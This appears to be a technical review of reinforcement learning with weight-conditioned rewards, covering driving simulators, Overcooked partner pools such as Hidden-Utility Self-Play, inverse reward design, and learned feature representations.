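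Gupta and colleagues tested UneVEn with eight predators and three prey, where at least three predators had to strike together to gain 1 point. With no penalty for failed attempts, the standard methods also solved the task. Some of them still solved it at a penalty of 0.004, but only UneVEn succeeded at 0.008, 0.012 and 0.016. Agents that learned the related rewards but acted only on the original weights failed at the higher penalties, so agents needed to act on easier rewards to succeed there.

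Agents trained at a penalty of 0.004 were also tested at 0.2 and 0.5 without further training. UneVEn's agents coped with both, because the network could recompute values for the new weights. The other methods' agents did not, because they had never learned to avoid failed attempts. In the strategy game StarCraft II, UneVEn outperformed the other methods on every map tested when the penalty for losing a unit equalled the reward for destroying an enemy unit. The method requires the designer to know the features and the original weights, and it needs a lot of computation when there are many features.

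### A policy that ignored its weights

Tang and colleagues had less success with a conditioned policy in Agar.io. Training was very unstable, and the policy hunted, attacked and cooperated at about the same rates whatever the weights, unlike the policies from separate runs.

They blamed the learning algorithm, PPO. It learns from episodes that the current policy has just played, and they argued that weights under which rewards are easy to earn come to dominate the updates. This is plausible, since dividing all the advantages in a batch by the same standard deviation does not even out differences between weight vectors. But they didn't test the explanation, for example by normalising the advantages separately for each vector.

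Two other explanations also fit, though neither has been tested directly. All the weights lay between 0 and 1, and the agents always earned points for eating the scripted cells, so a single compromise behavior may have scored fairly well under every draw. The draws may also have interfered with each other. Under weights that reward attacks, the network learns to keep its distance from the partner. If it carries that behavior over to the other weights, the agents never get close enough to discover cooperation. This interference can't happen when each draw is trained in a separate run.

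### Self-play driving

The clearest successes come from simulated driving, where one policy controls all the cars and each car has its own weights. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, trained such a policy in the simulator Gigaflow. The policy drove 1.6 billion km during training, at 42 years of driving per hour on one machine with eight GPUs. It set new records on three driving benchmarks without human driving data, and averaged 17.5 years of continuous simulated driving between incidents.

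According to *SHRED* (2026), Gigaflow's cars, cyclists and pedestrians all follow the same equations of motion, and their variety comes mainly from the conditioning inputs. But good benchmark results don't prove that a policy responds to its weights, since a policy that ignored them could also drive well. Sisask and colleagues measured the response directly when they built a similar system for the Estonian city of Tartu. Their map has 436 km of lanes, and each episode puts 32 vehicles in an area 200 metres square. The reward has these main terms:

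| Event or condition | Range of the coefficient |
|---|---|
| Hitting another vehicle | 0 to 1 |
| Hitting the road border | 0 to 1 |
| Crossing a red-light line | 0 to 1 |
| Harsh acceleration, braking or cornering, per step | 0 to 0.01 |
| Keeping to the lane centre, per step | 0.000025 to 0.0025 |
| Pointing along the road, per step | 0.000025 to 0.025 |
| Reaching a waypoint | Fixed at 0.25 |

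The coefficients are drawn uniformly, except for those of the two lane terms, where half the draws come from the lowest part of the range. No coefficient changes sign, so no car is rewarded for crashing.

Sisask and colleagues trained two networks of about 600,000 parameters each, a tenth the size of Gigaflow's. Each took 8 to 10 days to train on one GPU. The simpler network, Deep Sets, trained on 630 years of driving, and the slower Transformer on 57 years. Gigaflow's cars drove for 17.5 years and just over 3 million km between incidents, which implies an average speed of about 20 km/h. If its cars trained at that speed, their 1.6 billion km of training amounts to roughly 9,000 years of driving.

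Neither network came close to Gigaflow on CARLA, a driving simulator that scores both progress and rule-keeping:

| CARLA benchmark | Deep Sets | Transformer | Gigaflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaderboard 1.0 test routes | 30 | 29 | 93 |
| LAV | 27 | 17 | 99 |
| Longest6 | 18 | 23 | 92 |

On Waymax, which uses recorded traffic scenes, the gap was smaller, with scores of 93.6, 96.4 and 99.2. Conditioning can't explain the gap, because Gigaflow used it too. Sisask and colleagues point to other causes, such as unfamiliar maps, the lack of a reward for stopping at stop signs, and red-light rules that differ between their simulator and CARLA.

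### What the coefficients changed

Sisask and colleagues recorded how often events occurred under different coefficients during the last tenth of the Transformer's training. Cars hit the road border less often as its coefficient rose to about 0.25, but above that value the coefficient made no difference.

These results suggest that hitting the border brings little benefit unless the penalty is close to zero. The size of the rewards supports this. At 10 metres per second, the penalty is twice the coefficient, so a coefficient of 0.25 cancels the reward from two waypoints. A car can rarely gain two waypoints by cutting across the border, and the hits that remain are probably mistakes. This would be one of the flat stretches described earlier, where the weights change but the best policy doesn't. However, the plateau could also come from a network that had stopped responding to high coefficients.

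Collisions between cars depended on both drivers. Cars with a collision coefficient below 0.1 make up a tenth of the traffic, so both cars have one in 1% of pairs. These pairs accounted for 8% of collisions. In 49% of collisions, at least one car had a coefficient below 0.1. From these shares we can work out how the risk varies:

| Cars in the pair with a coefficient below 0.1 | Share of pairs | Share of collisions | Risk relative to the average pair |
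|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 81% | 51% | 0.6 |
| One | 18% | 41% | 2.3 |
| Both | 1% | 8% | 8 |

A high coefficient alone doesn't keep a careful driver from colliding, so a designer who wants to predict its collision rate also has to specify the traffic.

One input, each car's preferred position in its lane, had a smooth effect. It ranged from 0.3 metres left of the centre to 0.3 metres right. The cars kept close to their preferred position, except near the right-hand limit, where there may not have been enough room. Because this input changes the target inside a feature rather than the feature's weight, the best behaviour shifts gradually with it instead of jumping from one policy to another.

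The collision coefficient isn't purely a weight either, because a crash ends a car's run when the coefficient is 0.5 or above. The same driving then produces shorter runs and different feature totals, so a designer can't measure a policy at 0.4 and use a dot product to find its return at 0.6. The same rule applies to hitting the road border, but the number of border hits didn't change at 0.5, which is consistent with most of them being mistakes.

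No coefficient could correct the policy's behaviour at some red lights. The simulator penalises a car for crossing a coloured line, but the line covers only the lane that enters the intersection, and some cars drove around it through the oncoming lane. Sisask and colleagues attributed about 16% of the 110 red-light violations they inspected to this detour, and most of the rest to differences between the two simulators' rules. The feature is zero when a car goes around the line, so the car receives no penalty whatever the coefficient. Raising the coefficient only makes the detour more attractive compared with crossing the line. Sisask and colleagues propose a further penalty for driving through an intersection while the light is red.

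### Weights as a control after training

Several groups in 2026 used the weights to choose a policy's behaviour after training. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* used one policy with ten weights to create aggressive, normal and cautious traffic for testing other driving systems. All five systems did worse in cautious traffic than in aggressive. In difficult scenes, one that imitates human driving scored 24 out of 100 among aggressive cars and 10 among cautious ones. This is probably because cautious cars hesitate and block the road, so the tested car runs out of time.

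*TerraTransfer* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) and *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (Rowe, Girgis and colleagues, 2026) also drew new weights for each car in each episode. Both aimed to train a robust policy on simple scene data and then use it to teach a second policy that drives from camera images. The *TerraTransfer* policy drove 2.4 billion km in 96 hours on 16 GPUs.

*CounterPlay* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2026) came closest to reward randomisation. It searched a weight-conditioned driving policy for behaviour that the policy's normal weights failed to produce. When a car failed to reach its goal, the algorithm went back to an earlier moment and tried again with five weight settings, from cautious to aggressive. It judged each attempt by whether the car reached its goal in time without harming others, and ignored the reward under the changed weights. It then trained the policy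 to imitate the successful attempts when given its normal weights.

About 41% of these searches produced an acceptable attempt, and 88% of those succeeded again when the algorithm repeated them with fresh randomness. The table gives the policy's scores on difficult scenes and the share of tests that ended in a collision it had caused:

| Weights during the test | Score before | Collisions before | Score after | Collisions after |
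|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 58.5 | 3.75% | 66.6 | 2.57% |
| Halfway | 64.2 | 4.03% | 73.6 | 1.79% |
| Aggressive | 69.9 | 4.38% | 73.6 | 1.92% |

Switching the original policy to the aggressive weights raised its score by 11 points without further training, but also caused more collisions. The search improved both measures under all three settings. The same amount of ordinary training left the score under normal weights at 58.7, and retrying with unchanged weights raised it only to 59.8. The retries were therefore useful because of the new weights. Most of the gain came from the aggressive setting, because a search with only those weights reached 65.8. Wei and colleagues chose all five settings by hand, so the experiment doesn't show how well randomly drawn weights would work.

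*Coachable Agents for Interactive Gameplay* (Capobianco, van Seijen and colleagues, 2026) added weighted style rewards to a fixed reward for the main task in racing and action games. In the racing game Gran Turismo 7, a player can set weights for saving tyres or fuel. High weights delayed the next pit stop by up to 60% but made each lap 2 to 3 seconds slower. A negative weight on saving tyres made the car drift through corners, which positive weights had not done.

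Their second game, Horizon Forbidden West, involves fights against machines and had 18 styles, such as using traps or a particular weapon. When a player switched from one weapon style to another, the agent changed weapons after 3.5 steps on average, or 0.7 seconds. The researchers also compared the conditioned agent with specialists that each trained on one style. The style score measures how closely the agent followed the request:

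| Style | Style score, conditioned | Style score, specialist | Win rate, conditioned | Win rate, specialist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close combat | 0.90 | 0.92 | 83% | 86% |
| Traps | 0.98 | 0.99 | 92% | 95% |
| One chosen weapon | 1.00 | 1.00 | 88% | 91% |
| Shock damage | 0.41 | 0.56 | 99% | 71% |
| Removing canisters | 0.37 | 0.34 | 96% | 65% |

The conditioned agent nearly matched the specialists on three styles and beat the canister-removal specialist on both measures. Compared with the shock-damage specialist, it followed the style less closely but won more often, so the two agents may have learned different trade-offs. Capobianco and colleagues suggest that practising other styles improves exploration and helps the network learn the game better.

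In most training episodes, only one style had a nonzero weight, and that weight was random. Drawing all 18 weights independently gave much worse results, partly because many styles conflict. If the weights all had the same range, one would be more than twice as large as every other in only about 1 in 131,000 independent draws. The tests also favoured agents trained on one style at a time, because they used one style at a time.

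The agents also depended on relabelling. The algorithm stored past steps and, each time it reused one, computed the reward under four additional weight vectors. Without relabelling, both win rate and style score fell sharply. PPO can't use this method directly, because it learns from actions that the current policy has just taken under the weights it was given.

### Why conditioning failed in Agar.io and worked elsewhere

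On-policy learning can't be the whole reason for the failure in Agar.io, because the driving studies also used PPO. The amount of data is a better candidate. Sisask and colleagues' Transformer was trained on 57 years of driving, or about 18 billion steps at ten steps per second, and Wei and colleagues' policy started from 100 billion steps, compared with 60 million for the other methods in Agar.io. This explanation is untested, because nobody has trained the Agar.io policy for longer, and Sisask and colleagues report the effect of the coefficients for only one of their two networks.

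Narrow ranges may also help, since cars with different driving weights still need most of the same skills. But the Agar.io weights were also between 0 and 1, so it may matter more whether different draws require opposite behaviour. Even a reckless car has to follow the road, whereas the Agar.io weights determine whether an agent should hunt beside its partner or eat it. Only Capobianco and colleagues isolated the effect of how weights are drawn, and they used a game with a single learning agent.

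A fixed goal reward gives the agent something worth learning whatever weights are drawn. The driving policies are rewarded for reaching waypoints, and Capobianco and colleagues' agents are rewarded for their main task. Agar.io also had a fixed reward, for eating scripted cells, so such a reward isn't enough to make conditioning work. It may still be necessary in driving, but none of these studies tested this by removing it.

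How the weights enter the network could also matter. Sisask and colleagues' Transformer uses them to adjust its internal representation of every object the car observes, which makes them hard for the network to ignore. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* added its ten weights to the other inputs and still obtained distinct driving styles, so a special design is not always necessary, though it might have helped in Agar.io.

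A designer can at least detect the failure with little computation by fixing the reward weights at several values and measuring the policy's feature expectations at each. If the feature expectations hardly differ between weights that should produce different behaviour, searching over reward weights with that policy will find nothing new, and separate training runs are safer.

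## Features written by hand and the behaviours they can reach

If two policies have the same feature expectations, they earn the same return under every weight vector, because the return is w · μ(π). In Monster-Hunt, a pair of agents can wait for the monster in the top-left or bottom-right corner. The grid is symmetric, so both policies produce the same expected numbers of joint catches, apples and solo encounters if the starting positions are symmetric too. No choice of weights can make one corner more rewarding than the other, so which one a pair settles on depends on chance during training.

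This matters when the pairs are used as training partners, because an agent that has only trained with partners who wait in one corner may fail with someone who waits in the other.

### Events without a feature

An agent can't seek or avoid an event for its own sake if no feature records it, though it may still cause the event as a means to something else. For example, a kitchen game might reward picking up a dish but have no feature for putting one on the counter. An agent that can carry only one item has to put each dish down before picking up the next, so it may cover the counters with dishes. The designer can't vary the two habits separately because putting dishes down has no weight of its own.

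Events that involve two agents need a feature of their own. Suppose Monster-Hunt had one feature for "agent 1 touches the monster" (x₁) and another for "agent 2 touches the monster" (x₂). Agent 1's rewards would have to satisfy three conditions:

| Who touches the monster | Agent 1's reward in the game | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 only | −2 | w₁ |
| Agent 2 only | 0 | w₂ |
| Both | 5 | w₁ + w₂ |

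The first two rows require w₁ = −2 and w₂ = 0, so a joint catch gives −2 instead of 5. Raising w₂ to 7 corrects the joint catch, but agent 1 then also gains 7 points whenever its partner meets the monster alone. Agent 1 still loses 2 points for its own touch whether or not the partner is there, so at any given step it does better to let the partner go alone. Cooperation requires the reward for touching the monster to depend on what the partner does, and separate features can't represent that dependence.

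Adding the product x₁x₂ as a third feature with a weight of 7 solves the problem, since −2 + 0 + 7 = 5. The reward is still linear in the weights. Tang and colleagues get the same result by recording joint catches and solo encounters as separate events. But ten yes-or-no events have 45 pairs and 1,023 combinations of one or more events, so a designer can't add every combination and has to guess which ones matter.

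### Goals that fit no reward

Some goals can't be expressed as a reward even with a feature for every combination of state and action. Suppose, for example, that a robot alternates between two rooms regardless of its actions, and can keep left or right in each. Its owner doesn't mind which side it chooses as long as it chooses the same side in both rooms.

Let L₁ and R₁ be the discounted rewards for always keeping left and always keeping right in room 1, and let L₂ and R₂ be the same for room 2. The consistent policies have returns L₁ + L₂ and R₁ + R₂, and the inconsistent ones have returns L₁ + R₂ and R₁ + L₂. The two pairs have the same sum, so the consistent policies can't both have higher returns than the two inconsistent ones.

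Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that some sets of acceptable policies cannot be expressed by any Markov reward, meaning one that depends only on the current situation and action. In the two-room example, the designer can get around this by adding the robot's last choice to the state and rewarding the robot for repeating it.

The limit matters less for a random search than for a designer who has to write a single reward. Each of the two consistent policies is optimal under some weights, so separate draws can find both. Whoever runs the search still needs something other than a weighted sum of the features to pick them out of the results, because no such sum ranks both above the inconsistent policies.

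### Partners with hidden preferences

The largest test of hand-written features comes from research on agents that cooperate with people. The usual benchmark in this research is Overcooked, a simplified video game in which two cooks share a kitchen. They put three ingredients in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, pick it up with a dish and deliver it for a reward.

An agent that trains only with a copy of itself tends to learn habits that fail with any other partner. Several methods therefore first train a pool of varied partners and then train an adaptive agent to play with all of them. One of these methods, fictitious co-play, also includes earlier versions of each partner in the pool to represent less skilled players.

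Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, found a preference that such pools missed. In their Distant Tomato kitchen, onion soup and tomato soup earn the same reward, but fetching tomatoes takes more walking. Every partner in the fictitious co-play pool learned to cook only onion soup. The adaptive agent had therefore never trained with a partner who preferred tomatoes, and it put onions into pots where its partner had started a tomato soup, producing a mixed soup that earned no reward.

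Their remedy, Hidden-Utility Self-Play (HSP), applies reward randomisation to the partners. Two cooks learn together. One maximises the game's reward, and the other maximises a weighted sum of events that only it receives. After training, the cook with the hidden reward joins the pool. In the three kitchens that serve only onion soup, Yu and colleagues drew each weight from a short list:

| Event | Possible weights |
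|---|---|
| Taking an onion from the dispenser | −10, 0, 10 |
| Taking a dish from the dispenser | 0, 10 |
| Taking a ready soup from the pot | −10, 0, 10 |
| Putting an onion in the pot | −10, 0, 10 |
| Delivering a soup | −10, 0 |
| The game's own reward for an order | 0, 1 |

These lists allow 216 weight vectors, and Yu and colleagues trained 36 partners for each kitchen. The two kitchens with tomatoes have 11 weights each. Distant Tomato allows 34,992 vectors, so 36 draws cover about a thousandth of them.

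The lists contain a lot of the designers' knowledge. In Distant Tomato, taking a tomato is worth 0, 10 or 20 points, while taking an onion is worth −5, 0 or 5. No draw penalises taking tomatoes, and two thirds reward it. In half of all draws, the partner gets nothing for completed orders, so it has no direct reason to deliver soup, and the adaptive agent has to learn to deliver it.

### Removing near-duplicates

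Many weight vectors lead to the same behaviour, so HSP keeps only 18 of the 36 partners. It counts how often each event occurs when a partner plays, divides each count by the largest count for that event, and adds up the differences between partners. Starting from a random partner, it repeatedly adds the one that raises the total difference most.

This rule favours variety but doesn't reliably exclude copies. Suppose partner P puts 10 onions in pots per game and takes no dishes, while partner R takes 4 dishes and puts in no onions. After the division, P and R differ by 2. A partner halfway between them, with 5 onions and 2 dishes, differs by 1 from each and adds 2 to the total. A copy of P also adds 2, because it differs by 0 from P and by 2 from R.

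Yu and colleagues then add 18 partners trained on the game's reward with maximum entropy population-based training (MEP), which gives a bonus for variety across the pool. The adaptive agent trains with all 36 partners for 100 million steps. It has a memory, so it can infer a partner's preferences during a game. Training needed large batches. It became unstable with 50 or 100 parallel games instead of 300, and it broke down in three kitchens. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the unusually varied partners, which make the policy gradient noisier.

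They tested the filter by pairing the agent with models that imitate recorded human play. Without the filter, the pool had 54 partners, and the average score fell from 160 to 139 in Coordination Ring and from 107 to 84 in Counter Circuit. They conclude that duplicates harm the adaptive agent. However, an agent trained with 36 unfiltered partners with hidden rewards and no MEP partners scored 158 and 97. That pool should contain as many duplicates, so duplicates can't fully explain the drop.

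### How HSP did with scripted partners and people

The imitation models showed little difference between the methods. HSP scored slightly higher than the others in one kitchen and about the same as MEP in the other two. Yu and colleagues point out that these models cover only a narrow part of what people do, so they also wrote scripted partners with strong habits. The table compares HSP with the best of three other methods, which are fictitious co-play, MEP and a method that rewards variety in trajectories:

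| Kitchen | Partner's habit | Best other method | HSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | Puts onions in pots | 334.8 | 376.8 |
| Coordination Ring | Puts onions on counters | 124.0 | 121.2 |
| Coordination Ring | Puts dishes on counters | 107.3 | 115.4 |
| Counter Circuit | Puts onions on counters | 88.9 | 107.5 |
| Counter Circuit | Puts dishes on counters | 57.2 | 78.5 |
| Distant Tomato | Puts tomatoes in pots | 23.3 | 277.9 |
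| Many Orders | Puts tomatoes in pots | 282.6 | 317.8 |

The largest gain by far is in Distant Tomato, where HSP's features include the partner's preference and the other pools contain no partner with a similar one. The adaptive agent also received extra rewards in this kitchen for useful tomato pickups and placements during the second stage. The other methods received the same rewards and still failed, so the partners must have made the difference.

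HSP did clearly better in Counter Circuit, which is more surprising because Yu and colleagues gave no weight in any kitchen to placing items on counters, although their general list of events includes it. HSP may have done better because a partner with a weight of 10 on taking dishes has to put them somewhere, so the pool may include partners that clutter the counters even though none is rewarded for doing so.

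For the human study, Yu and colleagues recruited 60 people, 12 for each kitchen, and slowed the agents to human speed. The participants first played freely and ranked the four agents. They preferred HSP in every kitchen except Coordination Ring, where they ranked MEP higher. Each then played 24 games, aiming for the highest score. HSP averaged about 157 points in Counter Circuit, where MEP averaged 136, and 383 in Many Orders, where the next best method averaged 324.

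In Distant Tomato, HSP was the only agent that ever correctly added tomatoes to a pot that already held some, yet its average score was the lowest of the four, at 319 compared with 336 for fictitious co-play. Scores varied too much between games to conclude much from this gap, but the result suggests that understanding tomato lovers brings few points when people are trying to score highly and onions are the better choice. Free play is a better test of whether the agent adapts to people's preferences.

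### The lemma and the space actually searched

Yu and colleagues support their approach with a lemma. For any policy that depends only on the current state, they prove that some hidden reward makes it part of a Nash equilibrium. Read literally, this is easy to satisfy, because a reward of zero everywhere would do. The proof establishes something stronger by adding an entropy bonus, so that the best policy depends on how much better one action is than another. It then constructs a reward that satisfies

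Q(s, a) − Q(s, a*) = α ln[π(a | s) / π(a* | s)],

where a* is the action the policy chooses most often in state s, Q is the value of an action, and α is the size of the bonus. If a person goes clockwise 90% of the time and anticlockwise 10%, then with α = 1 clockwise has to be worth ln 9, or about 2.2 points more.

This construction needs a separate number for every state and action, whereas the search has only 6 or 11 weights. The lemma therefore doesn't show that the search can produce every human habit. In Coordination Ring, the cooks walk around a central counter and keep blocking each other unless they agree on a direction. Participants named this blocking as the most annoying problem in the kitchen. No event records the direction, and both directions produce roughly the same event counts, so the weights can't favour one. The MEP partners may add some of the missing variety, since their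 bonus rewards different actions even when the events are the same.

The lemma also leaves out people who adapt to their partner during a game. Yu and colleagues limit their claim to people with fixed, consistent habits.

### Event weights as a test of other agents

Researchers soon used partners with random event weights to test agents as well as to train them. *ZSC-Eval* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark for zero-shot coordination, which means working with partners that an agent has not trained with. Each test partner receives the game's reward plus a weighted sum of events, with only a few nonzero weights. The game's reward discourages sabotage, but because it is fixed, the size of the random weights now affects which behaviour is best.

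The benchmark selects partners by the responses they require, since two partners who require the same response test the same skill. For each candidate, it trains an agent to respond as well as possible and counts the events in their games. It then looks for a set of candidates whose matrix of dot products between event counts has a large determinant. Two identical lists of counts make the determinant zero, so this rule excludes exact copies, unlike HSP's. It also excludes a response that produces every event exactly half as often as another, although such a response might require a different skill.

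Wang and colleagues compared the benchmark's ranking of five methods with a ranking from games with people. In Counter Circuit, the two rankings matched exactly, with a correlation of 1.00. The correlation with the human ranking fell to 0.60 when the partners were models of human play and 0.10 when they came from ordinary self-play. In Coordination Ring, the benchmark and the human models both had a correlation of 0.90. The sample is small, with two kitchens and five methods, but the agreement suggests that random event weights capture some of the ways people differ. In a football game with three attackers, HSP reached 80% of the best possible result and the other methods that train with pools reached 75% to 81%, so HSP's partners gave it no clear advantage there.

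*Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) compares three training pools in a harder version of Overcooked. Each adaptive agent played with 12 new partners that also had event weights:

| Training pool | Open | Hallway | Forced Coordination | Ring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious co-play | 427 | 366 | 56 | 289 |
| MEP | 437 | 440 | 50 | 336 |
| Event weights | 470 | 454 | 79 | 640 |

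The event-weighted pool came first in every kitchen, though in Hallway its lead was smaller than the uncertainty. The test favours this pool because its training partners and the test partners come from the same kind of reward. The pool also didn't help every method. In Open, an agent trained with partners generated by a neural network scored 682 when the network was trained on the MEP pool, but 574 when it was trained on the event-weighted pool.

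Tests with people are less biased. *CooT* (Wang, Chuang and colleagues, 2025) compared four agents in a study with 36 participants in Coordination Ring. HSP earned the lowest return, with 40.5 points compared with 53.0 for MEP and 63.5 for the paper's own agent. That agent had learned from 36 agents trained to respond to HSP's partners, and it chose its responses using its memory of previous games. Event-weighted partners can thus be useful for training even when HSP's adaptive agent makes poor use of them.

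In Coordination Ring, HSP did worse than MEP with human partners in both this study and the ZSC-Eval study, and Yu and colleagues' own participants preferred MEP. We would expect this if the main difficulty is agreeing on a direction, which the features don't record, but none of the studies tested that explanation.

In 2026 some researchers chose the test weights systematically instead of drawing them at random. *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (2026) builds 12 partners from groups of kitchen tasks such as washing plates, plating and delivering. Within each group, the weights of two tasks take every combination of −30 and +20, and a third task's weight is always +20. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) selects 12 partners from 24 or 60 candidates with ZSC-Eval's determinant rule.

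Partners with random weights may help for reasons other than their varied preferences. *OvercookedV2* (2025) attributes many failures in the original game to unfamiliar states, which an agent can reach when its partner moves slightly differently. A partner with random weights also creates unusual situations, so it could improve an agent that never learns to recognise preferences. Changing the kitchen can create such situations too. According to *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025), training in many environments may be much more effective than training with many partners. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) combines the two and outperforms earlier methods in Overcooked, including in games with people.

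### When the missing feature matters

A missing feature makes HSP's partners somewhat less varied. It can do more harm when an agent acts on the reward directly, because the agent may ignore something that people care about. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) proposed a partial remedy in *Inverse Reward Design*. Their agent treats the designer's weights as evidence about what the designer wants, and assumes only that those weights led to good behaviour in the environment the designer had in mind.

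Their example is a robot that crosses grass and dirt to reach a target. The designer has never thought about lava, and the robot meets it only after deployment. Let w̃ be the weights the designer wrote and w the true ones. The robot assumes that designers are more likely to write weights that produce a high true return:

P(w̃ | w) ∝ exp(β w · μ(π_w̃)).

Here π_w̃ is the policy that the written weights produce in the original environment, and β measures how carefully the designer chose them. That environment contains no lava, so the lava total is zero for every policy and the true lava weight drops out of the formula. The written weights therefore leave the robot as uncertain about that weight as it was at the start.

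A cautious robot can account for that uncertainty by planning for the worst case. Suppose a shortcut crosses three squares of lava and saves ten steps, each with a penalty of 0.1 points. If the lava weight could be anything from −5 to 5, the shortcut gains 1 point from the saved steps but could lose 15 on the lava, so the robot takes the longer route.

This works only if the robot has a feature that distinguishes lava. If its features record only the number of steps and arrival at the target, the shortcut is better under every weight vector that penalises steps, so being unsure about the weights doesn't make the robot more careful. The same would be true of the simulated cars that drove around the line at a red light.

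### Allowing for rewards outside the feature list

Liu and colleagues, in their work on correlated proxies, allow for a wider range of mistakes. A proxy is the reward that the designer wrote down as a stand-in for the true one. They assume that the proxy and the true reward have a correlation of r over the steps taken by a reference policy, such as one already in use. The new policy then maximises its return under the worst reward that satisfies this condition. After scaling the rewards to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the reference policy, the objective is

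r · E[R_proxy] − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − E[R_proxy]²).

E[R_proxy] is the new policy's average proxy reward, and χ² measures how much its occupancy measure differs from the reference policy's. The true reward can be any function of the state and action, so it can depend on things the designer never listed.

For example, suppose a delivery robot's proxy is +1 for a step that makes progress and −1 for one that doesn't. The reference policy makes progress half the time, and whether or not it does, it is on the lawn half the time. No feature mentions the lawn. One new policy always makes progress and stays on the lawn half the time, and another always makes progress but never leaves the lawn. The proxy gives both a score of 1. With r = 0.8, the objective gives these results:

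| New policy | Proxy score | χ² | Worst-case score |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the lawn half the time | 1 | 1 | 0.80 |
| Always on the lawn | 1 | 3 | −0.05 |

So the method can protect something that isn't on the feature list, but it does this by keeping the robot's behaviour close to the reference policy, without inferring that people dislike damage to lawns. A robot that always makes progress and never touches the lawn also scores −0.05. If the reference policy already spends too much time on the lawn, the method preserves that fault.

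The protection also depends on what the agent records. If the robot's state doesn't include whether it is on the lawn, the two policies have the same occupancy measure and the same score. The designer also has to choose r without knowing the true reward.

Liu and colleagues offer a second version in which the true reward must be a weighted sum of known features. The designer can then see from the worst-case weights which features the policy is most vulnerable to. In their experiments, both versions had better worst-case returns than an earlier method. But the linear version lacks the protection in the lawn example, because no weighted sum of the features can penalise driving on the lawn if the lawn isn't among them.

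In the general version, the correlation does not limit the reward in situations that the reference policy never visits, so the worst case can be arbitrarily bad. Assuming the worst about such situations makes sense for a robot near people, but it would keep a search from finding new behaviour. A pool of partners who only cook onion soup never encounters a kitchen full of half-finished tomato soups, and HSP gained most in those situations.

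## Learned and random features

A designer cannot easily list the events that matter for a simulated robot with dozens of joint readings, or for an agent that receives only camera images. A neural network can supply the features instead. The designer either trains the network on recorded behaviour without rewards or leaves its parameters at their random starting values, and then freezes it. The network's d outputs in a state s form the feature vector φ(s), and each random weight vector w defines a reward φ(s) · w.

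The search works as before, except that the designer no longer knows what each weight rewards. What a weight rewards depends on the task the network learned the features on.

### What each kind of network makes easy to reward

An autoencoder compresses the state into a short code and reconstructs the state from it. The code has to keep whatever the reconstruction needs, whether or not it matters for behaviour. In Monster-Hunt, a code of ten numbers could copy the agent's ten input coordinates. Some weights would then send an agent to the left or top edge. But no weights could reward stepping on an apple, because a weighted sum of coordinates has no peak where two positions coincide.

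Touati, Rapin and Ollivier (2022) encountered this problem in *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?*, in a maze where the state is the agent's position (x, y). If the features are also x and y, every reward has the form ax + by. In an empty square room, almost every such reward is highest in a corner, so a random search would find only four behaviours. None of the encoder-based methods they tried learned good policies for reaching goals in the maze, although (x, y) fully describes the state.

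A transition model predicts the next state from the current features and the action, so its features keep what influences the next step. An inverse model predicts which action led from one state to the next, so its features keep what the agent controls. In Monster-Hunt, an agent's own coordinates nearly always reveal its last move. An inverse model would therefore not need to record the apples or the monster, and if its features left them out, no draw of the weights could reward eating or hunting.

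Spectral features are learned from transitions between states. Training makes the features of successive states similar, while keeping the features uncorrelated and equally large over the whole dataset. These features, known as Laplacian eigenfunctions, change slowly along any path but differ between distant parts of the environment. If two rooms share a narrow door, one of these features is typically positive in one room and negative in the other, so its weight rewards staying in one of them.

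For positions on a ring, the main spectral features are a sine and a cosine of the position. Any weighted sum of the two is a wave with a single peak, and the weights set where the peak is. Touati and colleagues point out that these two features are enough to reach any position on the ring, however many it has.

Di Ventura and colleagues also describe Hilbert representations, which arrange the feature vectors so that the distance between two of them matches the travel time between their states. The reward for a step from s to s′ is (φ(s′) − φ(s)) · w, so the agent is rewarded for moving in the direction of w. As with the undiscounted change in distance between the Monster-Hunt agents, the best policies in a task that never ends are the same as if the reward were φ(s′) · w. Rewarding movement may help training, but it adds no new behaviours to the search.

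Latent prediction means predicting the features of the next state instead of the state itself. This suits camera images, because the network doesn't have to predict every pixel. But a network that gives every state the same features would predict perfectly, so these methods need a safeguard against this. A common safeguard is to compute the target features with a slowly updated copy of the network.

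*TD-JEPA* (Bagatella, Pirotta and colleagues, 2025) extends the prediction from one step to the whole future. Its predictor takes the current features, an action and a weight vector, and learns to predict the successor features of the policy for those weights. The method uses one network for the policy's input and another for the features that define rewards. For a robot in a building, the first might encode joint positions and speeds, and the second the building's layout.

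### Forward-backward representations

Most of these methods choose the features with one objective and then learn policies with another, so the features may not suit the policies. Touati and Ollivier introduced forward-backward representations in 2021 to learn both from a single objective.

The objective is to predict where each policy will spend its time. Let M_w(s, a, s′) be the expected discounted number of visits to s′ after the agent takes action a in state s and then follows the policy for weights w. A full table of these numbers would have a column for every state. The method approximates it with two networks:

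M_w(s, a, s′) ≈ F(s, a, w) · B(s′) ρ(s′).

Here ρ(s′) is the share of the dataset that s′ makes up. The forward network F gives d numbers for the starting point and the policy, and the backward network B gives d numbers for the destination. The value of an action under any reward r is the sum of r(s′) over future visits, so

Q(s, a) ≈ Σ F(s, a, w) · B(s′) ρ(s′) r(s′) = F(s, a, w) · E[B(s′) r(s′)].

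The policy depends on the reward only through the d averages on the right, which form the weight vector w. In each state, it takes the action with the largest F(s, a, w) · w. If the approximation were exact, this policy would be optimal for every reward, but in a continuous world that would take infinitely many features. With a finite number, as Touati and colleagues explain, the guarantee covers only rewards that are weighted sums of B's outputs, so the method belongs to the same family as the others. Its advantage is that B must encode whatever helps to predict long-term behaviour. The collapse that can occur in latent prediction can't satisfy this objective, because outputs of zero everywhere would predict no visits.

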